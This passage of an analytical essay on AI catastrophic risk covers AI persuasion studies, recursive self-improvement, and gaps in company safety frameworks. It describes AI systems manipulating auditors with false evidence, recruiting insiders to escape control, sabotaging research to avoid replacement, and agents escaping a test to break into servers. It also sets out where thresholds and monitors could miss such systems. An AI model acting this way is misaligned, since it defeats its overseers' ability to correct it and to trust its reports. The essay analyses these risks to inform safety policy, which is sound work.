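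The difficulty is getting people to talk to the AI. Researchers paid the participants in these studies, and few voters would spend fifteen minutes discussing tax policy with a campaign's chatbot without pay. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies much more than how persuasive it is, so reaching people may matter more than persuading them skillfully. An AI might also struggle to reach people if messaging services require users to prove they are human.

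But participants in the 2025 study stayed for seven exchanges on average, even though they could have left after two without losing any pay. And hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that owned a popular chatbot wouldn't have to buy their attention, and could influence many debates at once by choosing which positions its models will argue for. This could give AI companies power even if every campaign had equal access to AI. Rivals and journalists could test a public chatbot for bias, though a small bias might be hard to prove.

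People might also discount what an AI tells them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in Britain and the United States who imagined a campaign contacting them judged it more harshly for using AI and for trying to persuade them. But this second study measured what people thought of the campaign, not whether its arguments would persuade them.

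Knowing that the speaker is an AI seems to give little protection. Participants in Lin's experiment knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In the debates with GPT-4, about three-quarters of participants correctly guessed that their opponent was an AI. People who thought they were facing an AI were more likely to move towards their opponent's view, although they may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good. Researchers haven't found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive, and an AI acting secretly wouldn't label them anyway.

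### People with access or authority

An AI that wanted to escape, or to have somebody make a pathogen, might need to persuade only one system administrator or laboratory technician. Sotala suggests that people might free an AI voluntarily because they want a competitive advantage, have criminal or terrorist aims, believe the AI deserves freedom, feel sure it is safe, or are desperate, such as when they are dying and hope it can save them. AI Impacts similarly imagines AI systems that persuade people to hand over power by claiming to be a suffering, oppressed minority.

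Average effects are a poor measure of this kind of influence, because an AI that can contact a great many people might need only a tiny success rate. If each approach has a 0.5% chance of recruiting somebody, the chance of at least one recruit after 1,000 approaches is over 99%.

But someone may report it first. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that each person alerts their employer, who then blocks any further attempts. If the AI approaches people one at a time, its chance of recruiting somebody before anyone reports it is:

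0.5% ÷ (0.5% + 1%) = one in three

The AI's chance of success stays about the same however many employees it could contact, so running millions of copies would not help. The AI would have to become more persuasive or choose people less likely to report it. It could also try many organisations, and would have a new chance at each one that hadn't heard about the earlier attempts. Criminals running ordinary scams have an easier task because they can carry on after most victims complain.

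These percentages are only illustrative, and none of the experiments above measured either of them. We can't infer from a 20% increase in petition signers how many people would secretly help an AI that contacted them at work. Organisations can also require two people to approve a dangerous action, so one recruit wouldn't be enough.

An AI might have a better chance of manipulating people whose job is to talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems with harmful aims could influence the judgement of the people who audit them. Auditors expect such attempts, which should make them more careful, but they can't avoid long conversations with the system or refuse to consider its arguments. If the model can also produce plausible false evidence faster than they can check it, they might approve the model without doing anything that looks like a betrayal.

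### Long relationships and dependence

In most of these experiments, participants talked to a stranger for a few minutes, so the human debaters had no chance to build trust. People are often more willing to listen to a friend or their doctor, so Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know. But familiarity could also help the AI, because someone who has used the same assistant for years may trust it more than any politician or colleague.

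It is still unclear whether the effects of many conversations add up. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased online content could produce increasingly large shifts in opinions and voting preferences. Its experiments simulated a search engine, Twitter and the Alexa voice assistant, so they are only indirect evidence about long relationships with a chatbot. Even if the effects don't accumulate, an assistant that people consult every day could renew them before they fade.

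People may come to depend on an AI with hardly any persuasion, as in Sotala's example of the AI adviser that nobody dares to ignore. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how such dependence could lead to permanent loss of human control. People first transfer important decisions to AI, then gradually lose their real influence over them, and finally lose any realistic way to regain it. They stress that delegating decisions doesn't by itself mean that control is permanently lost, because people may still be able to overrule the AI, replace it or change the arrangement.

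This could give an AI much more power than winning arguments, but it takes time, because even a very clever AI can't build a long record of good advice quickly. To gain a major strategic advantage this way, it would probably need influence over many officials or over critical systems such as weapons and power grids. None of the experiments comes close to showing an AI with that much influence. But like the gradual automation described earlier, this route requires neither superhuman ability nor recursive self-improvement. The danger would depend more on how hard the AI was to replace than on its skill with words.

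## Will AI take over AI research before it becomes dangerous in other ways?

The argument so far has mostly treated AI research as something people do, but at the leading companies, people no longer do it alone. This raises a serious objection. Even if people could eventually build a dangerous system without AI's help, AI might take over AI research first. Premise 1 would then be true but irrelevant, because the danger would come through recursive self-improvement (RSI).

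The objection is right that nobody will try the purely human-led route. How much this matters depends on how much of the research AI does now and what else AI will be able to do by the time it does the rest.

### Who does the research in 2026?

AI already does most of the coding. It generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google's engineers now supervise teams of AI agents, and the company completed one complicated code migration six times faster than it could have a year earlier. At Anthropic, each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures from Favaro and Clark that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

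Lines of code are a poor measure of research, though. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that AI is automating some components of AI research and development, with humans still involved, but that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration.

AI can write most of the code without speeding up the research much, because research also involves waiting for experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. If coding takes up a quarter of a project, an AI that wrote all the code instantly would shorten the project by only a quarter.

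Research is human-led when humans choose the experiments, so evidence on AI's research judgement is more relevant here than evidence on its coding. Favaro and Clark compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. But making a good decision at one point in a project is easier than directing a project for months.

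Results on longer tasks are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but have low success rates on complex debugging. They also cite one study in which AI's research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in AI's judgement and execution. They caution that benchmark questions differ from the real problems of training a model.

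Experts disagree about whether AI's growing role at the leading companies is a sign that fully automated research is on the way. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers think it is, while others expect only better versions of today's tools.

By Cotra's test of parity, people probably still contribute more to AI research than AI does. If AI hasn't significantly sped up Google's research as a whole, removing it shouldn't slow that research much, but removing the people probably would.

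### When would AI's help feed on itself?

AI can contribute a lot to research without setting off an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even if the number of people and chips stays the same:

r × ε × s > 1

Here r is the return to research from the Jones model, ε is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and s is the number of ECI points gained per unit of the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. They estimate r at about 1 and s at about 6.5, so ε has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

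Suppose researchers make their algorithms 1% more efficient, which raises the ECI by about 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15.4% more productive, research effort goes up by 1%, which eventually makes the algorithms another 1% more efficient. Each gain then produces another of the same size. Successive gains get larger if each point adds more than 15.4%, and smaller if it adds less.

Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI. Spreading that gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 gives the present figure of about 9% per point, assuming the older model gave no help. For the figure to be 15%, AI would have had to make research more than nine times as productive.

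At 9%, the feedback would still be considerable. A 1% gain in efficiency would lead to another gain of about 0.6%, then about 0.3%, and so on. The gains would total about 2.4%, so AI would more than double the eventual effect of the original discovery without starting a self-sustaining acceleration.

### Why both numbers are uncertain

The 15% threshold depends heavily on the return to research. If research effort tripled each year, the threshold depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grew:

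| Growth in efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| × 1.5 | 0.4 | 42% |
| × 2.5 | 0.8 | 18% |
| × 3 | 1.0 | 15% |
| × 3.5 | 1.1 | 13% |
| × 10 | 2.1 | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues collected all of these growth rate estimates. The two highest cover the whole training process, while the others cover only pretraining. If the tenfold estimate is right, the threshold is about 7%, and a real gain of 9% per point would already exceed it.

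Other errors could raise the threshold. Companies have started using far more computing power to run AI for their own research, so research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year. If efficiency growth hasn't sped up to match, the return to research is below 1. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms and more training compute raise capability in the same way, which may be wrong if many algorithms work best at large scale.

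The 9% figure is probably too high as an average for the period, because the fourfold estimate is probably too high. In surveys, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per ECI point.

Experiments suggest smaller gains still. METR (2026) had open-source developers do some tasks with AI from late 2025 and some without it. Developers who had also taken part in its earlier study finished about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain. However, the true gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that would benefit most from AI may have been missing from the experiment. METR's earlier study found that developers were unreliable at judging how much AI sped them up.

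The need for chips reduces the effect further. By one estimate, researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a third of research effort comes from people, quadrupling their productivity multiplies total effort by only about 1.6, or about 3% per ECI point.

But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If AI really did make research four times as productive, and all of that gain came over the last 8 points, productivity would have risen about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow as models improve, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

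They also describe a way to estimate ε without asking people how productive they feel. Under certain assumptions, ε equals the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, multiplied by a number that measures how far better models can substitute for more copies. Older studies put that number between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 it would have to spend all of it.

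Nobody outside the companies knows the real share. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, which shows only that it was 1% or less at the start, since it can't exceed 100%. It could still be small today, or large enough to make the 9% figure badly out of date.

In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose". They are least certain about the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. I think AI progress probably wasn't sustaining itself when they made the calculation, but the gap between 9% and 15% is too uncertain to rely on.

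Crossing the threshold might also produce only a brief spurt of progress. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves. Progress then slows until somebody improves the other process. Some algorithms are close to a natural limit. For example, if a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

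Forecasters differ too. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast and the lower ones could both be reasonable, since an AI might be able to do all the research without making progress three times as fast.

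### What will AI get good at first?

Self-sustaining acceleration would matter most to the argument if it came before other dangerous abilities. Soares and Bensinger thought it might not, because an AI with a messy mind could learn to build deadly technology before it understood how its own mind worked.

A commenter on their post asked why AI research should be different from other fields. AI research is one of many things people do, so an AI about as good as people at everything would probably surpass them at AI research around the same time it surpassed them at other work. The commenter expected a lot of variation between tasks, and guessed that AI would become superhuman at between 15% and 60% of them before it became superhuman at AI research.

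This is a good objection to the idea that AI research must come last. But even if the commenter's guess is right, a dangerous ability could easily come first. It matters less whether AI surpasses people at AI research before most other tasks than whether it does so before it becomes dangerous at any one of them.

Researchers mostly expect AI to progress from coding to AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described AI that first helps with programming, then becomes more autonomous and eventually makes scientific discoveries. One researcher thought a model that was really good at coding would already be almost very good at AI research.

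However, 15 of the 25 distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A PhD student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Experts with decades of experience also struggle to recognise the valuable ones in advance.

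In interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. Company researchers have seen recent progress up close, but they also have other reasons to believe in automated AI research, and people who believe in it are more likely to join those companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and many were selected for their work on related subjects. The interviewers also didn't ask whether AI would learn to do AI research before it learned to design weapons, so the interviews only partly support the expectation that AI research will come first.

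How easily people can check the results may be a better guide to which comes first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which help with work throughout the economy. Only narrow capabilities have to improve for AI research to accelerate. AI could therefore keep getting better at raising benchmark scores and making training cheaper without making similar progress in business, politics or medicine.

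They think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because a computer can score many of the tasks involved. This supports the objection. A computer can measure whether a program runs faster, and an AI can try thousands of versions in the time a biologist needs for one experiment. On this view, AI would take over much of AI research before it became good at biological weapons design, political strategy and anything else that depends on slow or ambiguous feedback.

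But it is also easy to check whether a hack worked. The practice that makes an AI good at improving software would probably also make it good at breaking software, so even if AI sped up in only a few areas, cyberattacks would probably be one of them. And some AI research is hard to check. Measuring whether a program uses chips more efficiently is easy, but finding out whether a new model design works at full scale may take an enormous training run. Other sciences have the same problem, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies validating AI-generated ideas as science's new bottleneck.

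So far, AI has surpassed people in some important fields without first taking over AI research. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o changed political opinions more than elite debaters did in a later study, though the comparison is rough because the studies differ. OpenAI built that model when it was unclear whether AI helped with engineering at all. The model is therefore a fairly clean example of human-led research producing a superhuman ability, though not one that gives anybody catastrophic power.

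### Would a capable AI refuse to do the research?

Salib gives a different reason to doubt that RSI will come first: capable AIs may not want it. Suppose a company rewards an AI for making paper clips, and the AI comes to value bending metal. The AI trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor is then a powerful rival to the first AI for the world's metal.

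Copying itself exactly might not help the AI either. If it wants to maximise the amount of metal that it bends itself, each copy will want to bend the metal itself and will compete with the original.

Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities. Salib expects it to learn to recognise this risk first, then to improve AI, and finally to align a successor with its own goals, because most people can understand the risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore expects AI progress to level off at around human level until somebody solves alignment, "at least if AIs have their way".

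That condition is the weak point when humans direct the work. Language models could already explain the risk in 2024, and they now write much of the code for their successors because companies tell them to. Salib is writing about AIs that pursue their own goals, and accepts that people might use less self-aware systems as tools to improve AI. People might also improve AI past human level without its help, or run millions of human-level copies that together act like a superintelligence.

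An AI that objected to doing AI research could refuse, but the company could retrain it or use another model. Salib suggests that AIs might sabotage the research by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing misleading results. They would have another motive to do this, since companies tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. Sabotage might slow AI-assisted research enough to make human researchers more important again. But an AI that could secretly sabotage a leading company for months would already be dangerous, even if it had never improved itself.

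### What each order would mean

If AI becomes dangerous at hacking or weapons design while people still choose the experiments, the argument holds in practice. AI tools would have made this happen sooner, but it would not have required automating AI research.

If AI takes over AI research first, the objection is right about what will happen, and anyone forecasting the next few years should pay more attention to automated research than to what people could do alone. But this wouldn't show that recursive self-improvement is necessary. If a government banned automated AI research, people could continue the work more slowly, and the obstacles discussed earlier would determine how far they got.

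The likeliest case is a mixture, in which AI speeds up research that people still lead. The slowdown scenario gives an idea of how much difference this could make. There, growth in people and chips adds about 7 ECI points a year without AI's help. With a return to research of 1, the eventual rate with AI's help is:

yearly ECI gain = 7 ÷ (1 − 6.5 × ε)

| Gain in research effort per ECI point (ε) | Eventual ECI gain per year |
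|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 3% | 9 |
| 9% | 17 |
| 12% | 32 |
| Over 15% | No steady rate, because progress keeps accelerating |

At 9%, AI's help would make progress during the slowdown as fast as it was during the boom, so a gain of 50 points would take about three years instead of seven. People could still be choosing every experiment, and progress would still depend on companies adding people and chips.

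People could also remain in charge after progress became self-sustaining. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the threshold for self-sustaining progress depends on how much of each improvement feeds back into research, compared with how quickly further progress gets harder. It doesn't depend on how autonomous the AI is. The feedback can be strong even with humans in the loop, and it may be weak in a highly autonomous system if most of the system's ideas fail when tested.

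The threshold can also apply to an industry rather than a company. Suppose a gain in research ability at either of two companies leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large in that company's next model and 0.4 times as large in the other's. Neither company's progress would sustain itself alone. But if both made equal gains, each company's next gain would be 1.1 times as large, so progress would build on itself.

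A self-sustaining loop could be hard to notice at first. If each round of development takes six months and multiplies an extra gain by 1.1, the gain takes more than three and a half years to double. Meanwhile, a company without such a loop could be improving much faster just by buying more chips.

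## What would safeguards that watch for self-improvement miss?

Because a self-improvement loop is hard to notice at first, there is good reason to start looking for one early, and the leading AI companies have promised to do so. Each has published a safety framework that lists dangerous abilities, including AI research, and what the company will do if a model acquires them. The frameworks are voluntary, but they have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, so a gap in them could also become a gap in regulation.

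### Thresholds for AI research

The current versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) each set a threshold for AI self-improvement. A company can cross it if its models become able to do AI research or if they speed up AI progress.

| Company | What the models can do | How fast AI progresses | Planned response |
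|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("Critical") | Outperform human research scientists | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | Replace all its researchers and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Twice as fast, probably because of automated research | Tighter security, logs of all important AI development, alignment checks, outside review |
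| Google DeepMind | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Substantially faster than in the past, through the use of AI | Stronger protection against theft, and a written safety case before release or risky internal use |

OpenAI also has a lower threshold, "High", for a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. If a model crosses it, OpenAI must tighten security but doesn't have to stop.

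The speed thresholds deliberately leave out human-led progress, so Anthropic doesn't count acceleration from more staff, more chips or generally higher productivity. It defines doubling the rate of progress as fitting two years' gains into one. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. On the ECI slope used earlier, that means going from 14 points a year to 29. In the boom scenario, human researchers alone would add 17 points a year, so they could add 85 points in five years without crossing the threshold.

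This threshold could also miss a lot of automation. It requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also twice as fast as the best sustained rate Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. Suppose that best rate was 14 points a year, and that people and chips then grow as slowly as in the slowdown scenario, where people alone would gain 7. If AI's help raises the gain to 17, AI has more than doubled progress, but the threshold requires 28, so a shortage of chips would hide AI's contribution.

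OpenAI's speed threshold is higher still. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calculates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the threshold is reached, which would take about seven months at five times the normal speed. Three months at that speed would bring only 15 months' worth, but OpenAI doesn't define the threshold's "several months", or what counts as a new generation. The post also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 safety report that no outside evaluator had assessed.

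It instead suggests halting development when an independent body finds that METR's time horizon has reached two months. This rule would work better against human-led progress, because the length of task a model can complete doesn't depend on who did the research. However, the time horizon is measured on software tasks, so it would reveal little about a model's skill in biology or persuasion.

Thresholds based on ability have the same advantage. If people built a very capable general system without AI's help, it would probably be good at AI research too, so it would cross the threshold. These thresholds are likely to miss a more specialised system, such as one that is superhuman at hacking but has poor judgement about which experiments to run.

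Safeguards that watch for self-improvement also require difficult judgements. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold in its policy at the time. But it admitted that crossing the threshold was increasingly hard to rule out, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It now publishes reports on the risk that its most capable models will commit sabotage, so that its precautions don't depend entirely on that judgement.

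### Counting automation, or deterring it

Companies could also measure how much of their research AI does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that include how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems subvert the research, and what share of research spending goes on capital instead of labour. It recommends that companies and non-profit groups start collecting this data, with government support.

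Some of these metrics would be ambiguous. A rising capital share could mean that AI is replacing researchers, or just that people are buying more chips for their own experiments. How researchers spend their time is more informative, since it could show whether they still design experiments or only approve them.

A bigger problem is how to act on the numbers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Chan and colleagues don't set a level at which automation becomes excessive. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much AI contributes to their research, but neither has tied them to a limit. More practically, Chan and colleagues suggest instructing an AI to sabotage experiments to see whether the company's normal oversight catches it. That test would be useful even where people still led the research, provided AI agents ran the experiments.

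Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, approach the problem through national security. One danger they discuss is "intelligence recursion", in which AIs take over AI development and people have to steer a rapidly changing population of them. Their main proposal, however, is a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres.

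Deterrence covers more than recursive self-improvement, because a state has the same reason to fear a rival's weapon whether people or AIs did the research. Hendrycks and colleagues give examples such as AI that can locate hidden nuclear submarines, or a missile defence that removes an enemy's ability to strike back. But a state can only deter a project it knows about. Finding a large data centre is far easier for spies and satellites than finding a small team with a better algorithm, or telling whether people or AIs are choosing the experiments in either.

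### Limits on what AI may do

A company can also try to stop its models from helping with AI research. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited how much the model could help develop frontier language models, including work on training systems and chip design. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users would not have known, because the model would keep answering but less effectively. After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

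These limits applied to customers, while Anthropic continued to use its best model for its own research. In a thread Willison also quoted, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that this was the wrong way round. If the company with the best model couldn't use it for frontier research but everyone else could, Howard said, the frontier by definition would not advance. But the frontier could still advance, because the leading company's staff could improve on their model without its help, and a rival could use the model to overtake them. Howard's other point, that Anthropic's approach widens the gap between the leader and everyone else, is harder to dismiss.

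In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation for every frontier company based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and control over the pace of frontier development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt.

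Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this absurdly short. He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach the most worrying level. Six 14-day waits total 12 weeks.

Even 12 weeks overstates the delay, since research would continue with the older model. Suppose a company trains a much better model every six months, and each one would double its research effort. If the company has to use the old model for the first 90 days, it loses half its potential effort for half the time, or a quarter overall. It would lose a sixth with a 60-day wait and about 4% with a 14-day wait.

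In the growth model, a permanent loss of a quarter of research effort eventually lowers the ECI by about 2 points. Including the extra help that better models would have given, at 9% per point, the loss is between 4 and 5 points. At 17 points a year, that is a total delay of about three months, after which progress would be as fast as before. The main benefit of the wait would be time to examine each model before relying on it, which could be well worth having.

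### Four routes and four indicators

The usefulness of all these measures depends on how a dangerous system comes about. The table compares four routes, on the assumption that regulators or companies track AI's share of research work, test how well models do AI research, monitor the compute used in training, and test directly for dangerous abilities such as hacking and weapons design.

| Route | AI's share of research | AI research tests | Training compute | Direct tests |
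|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling by human teams | Doesn't fire | Fire late, and only for a general system | Fires first, often before training begins | Fire when the ability appears |
| New paradigm from a small group | Doesn't fire | Fire late, if anyone runs them | May never fire | Fire late, if anyone runs them |
| Many copies of one model | Fires only if the copies do AI research | Fire before mass copying, if each copy matches a human researcher | Fires for the original model, but ignores the copies | May miss what the copies can do together |
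| AI-run research | Fires first, as automation increases | Fire early | May not fire, since better algorithms need no bigger run | Fire late, with little time left |

When human teams scale up a model, compute gives the earliest warning, because a company needs chips, buildings and electricity long before it can start an unusually large training run. But compute is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. A tenfold increase adds about 15 ECI points on the slope used earlier, and nobody knows in advance whether a model with that higher score will be able to design a pathogen. Direct tests answer that question much better, but they can't be run until there is a model to test.

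A small group with a fundamentally better method could evade almost every safeguard. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, then after five years a company could match a model at that threshold with about 4 × 10^22 calculations, less than a hundredth as many. Even with the 19-fold improvement in the slowdown scenario, the company would need only about 5 × 10^23.

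Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable algorithms need large training runs, which is somewhat reassuring. A small group might have to find a rich partner and a big data centre before its method became dangerous, and monitoring compute would then give some warning. A new method that worked at small scale would be much harder to catch. Direct tests would detect the danger, but a small group might not have to run them, because a company's framework binds only that company and Amodei would exempt smaller developers from the proposed law.

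Safeguards that watch for self-improvement could miss harm done by many copies of a model. A model that could do whatever a person can do at a computer could probably do an AI researcher's job, and would then cross the ability thresholds at Anthropic and Google before anyone ran a hundred million copies. A model with weaker research skills might not cross them, but its owner could still put large numbers of copies to work on hacking or fraud, which would not raise AI's share of AI research.

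Running many copies of a model also makes direct testing harder. The attack on HAWK took several agents about 60 hours, so a short test of a single agent could easily have missed that ability. Google DeepMind tries to allow for this by giving models extra computing power and supporting software during tests. To monitor this route, regulators would also need to know how many chips are available to run a model after training.

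**AI-run research.** The metrics from Chan and colleagues would be most useful here, because AI's share of the work should rise visibly before AI takes over the research. Training compute could be misleading, because AI systems doing the research might greatly improve algorithms while the biggest training runs stayed the same size. They would still need chips for experiments, but an outsider couldn't easily tell whether a company was using its chips for experiments or to serve customers.

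Only direct tests could detect danger on all four routes, but they usually detect it later than other measures do. The best early warning of scaling by people is compute, and of AI-run research, automation metrics. A regulator that used only automation metrics might not detect a dangerous system built by people until it caused harm.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how a direct test can flag a model without any finding about self-improvement. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a broad goal. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet this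 threshold. In another announcement, OpenAI said that, given test results and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities.

The warning came late, though, because by August OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company's servers. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported a dispute over whether that incident had crossed the Critical line, while OpenAI was treating its newest model as only High. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Direct tests apply to every route, but people can still dispute the results.

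### The case for watching AI-run research

It still makes sense to watch for recursive self-improvement (RSI). Anthropic says it concentrates on AI research because this is easier to assess than research in other fields, and because faster AI progress could make every other threat in its policy develop very quickly. Unlike a system that only becomes better at hacking, one that becomes better at AI research could soon lead to systems that are better at hacking, virology and propaganda.

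Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites an estimate by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research that only dozens of top researchers produce the biggest innovations in AI. Davidson thinks capabilities might grow a thousandfold in a year if a company could run millions of equally good AI researchers, though a shortage of chips could stop this early on. Interviews with people who research AI produced much lower estimates, at 2 to 20 times the normal pace of progress. Either way, people would have less time to deal with every risk from AI, including job losses and misuse by governments.

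Faster progress also weakens the other safeguards. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" to flag that a model is approaching a dangerous ability. Suppose a company sets its alert 5 ECI points below the danger level. The time it has to prepare depends on how fast AI is improving:

| Pace of progress | ECI points per year | Time from alert to danger |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown, people only | 7 | 9 months |
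| Boom, people only | 17 | 3 to 4 months |
| Twice a normal pace of 14 points (Anthropic's example) | 29 | 2 months |
| Five times that pace (roughly OpenAI's Critical threshold) | 70 | 4 weeks |

Nine months of warning might be enough to develop some defences and fix the most important software, but four weeks would barely be enough to repeat the tests. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust its alerts if progress becomes too fast for its safety margin, but it can only do so if somebody is measuring the pace. The table shows that human researchers alone could shorten the warning to three or four months, so the company should measure all progress, not just the part that comes from AI.

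Another reason is that people may gradually lose the ability to supervise the process. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, worries that they might keep approving steps they no longer understand because the AI assures them that the steps are safe. Judges already tend to defer to fairly simple systems that predict whether a defendant is high-risk. In human-led research, people at least understand why they chose each experiment, even if the resulting model surprises them.

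Rules about recursive self-improvement (RSI) are hard to write when people don't agree on what it is. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which going ahead with RSI would make sense. Members soon realised they had different scenarios in mind. Some imagined today's AI but much better at hacking and mathematics, while others imagined robot factories or minds that people couldn't understand at all. Their conditions ranged from fixing cyber vulnerabilities to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI.

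Several of those conditions would be just as useful if human researchers rather than AI did the research. Better-protected computers and laboratories with tighter security would resist a hacking system whoever built it.

### What the frameworks cover besides AI research

A critic could fairly say that hardly anyone proposes relying on RSI as the only warning sign. All three company frameworks also have thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have them for cyberattacks, and Anthropic has given Fable 5 separate safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assess risks including cyber offence and harmful manipulation. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit the code and California's law.

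These thresholds should catch many human-led systems well before a global catastrophe. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a far lower threshold than the ten million deaths in Sotala's definition of a catastrophe.

Safeguards cover manipulation less thoroughly. OpenAI's first framework had a threshold for persuasion, whose highest level was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company now handles persuasion through other measures, such as restricting political campaigning and investigating influence operations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI should still measure the risk, even if society also needs to respond to it.

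Mowshowitz has a good point, because rules about political campaigns do little to stop an AI that recruits a laboratory technician or misleads its own auditors. OpenAI does mention social engineering under "long-range autonomy", which it studies but doesn't track as closely as hacking or biology. Google DeepMind has kept a threshold for harmful manipulation but calls it exploratory. The company recommends only moderate security for models that cross the threshold, partly because it expects such harm to develop more slowly and society to have some defences.

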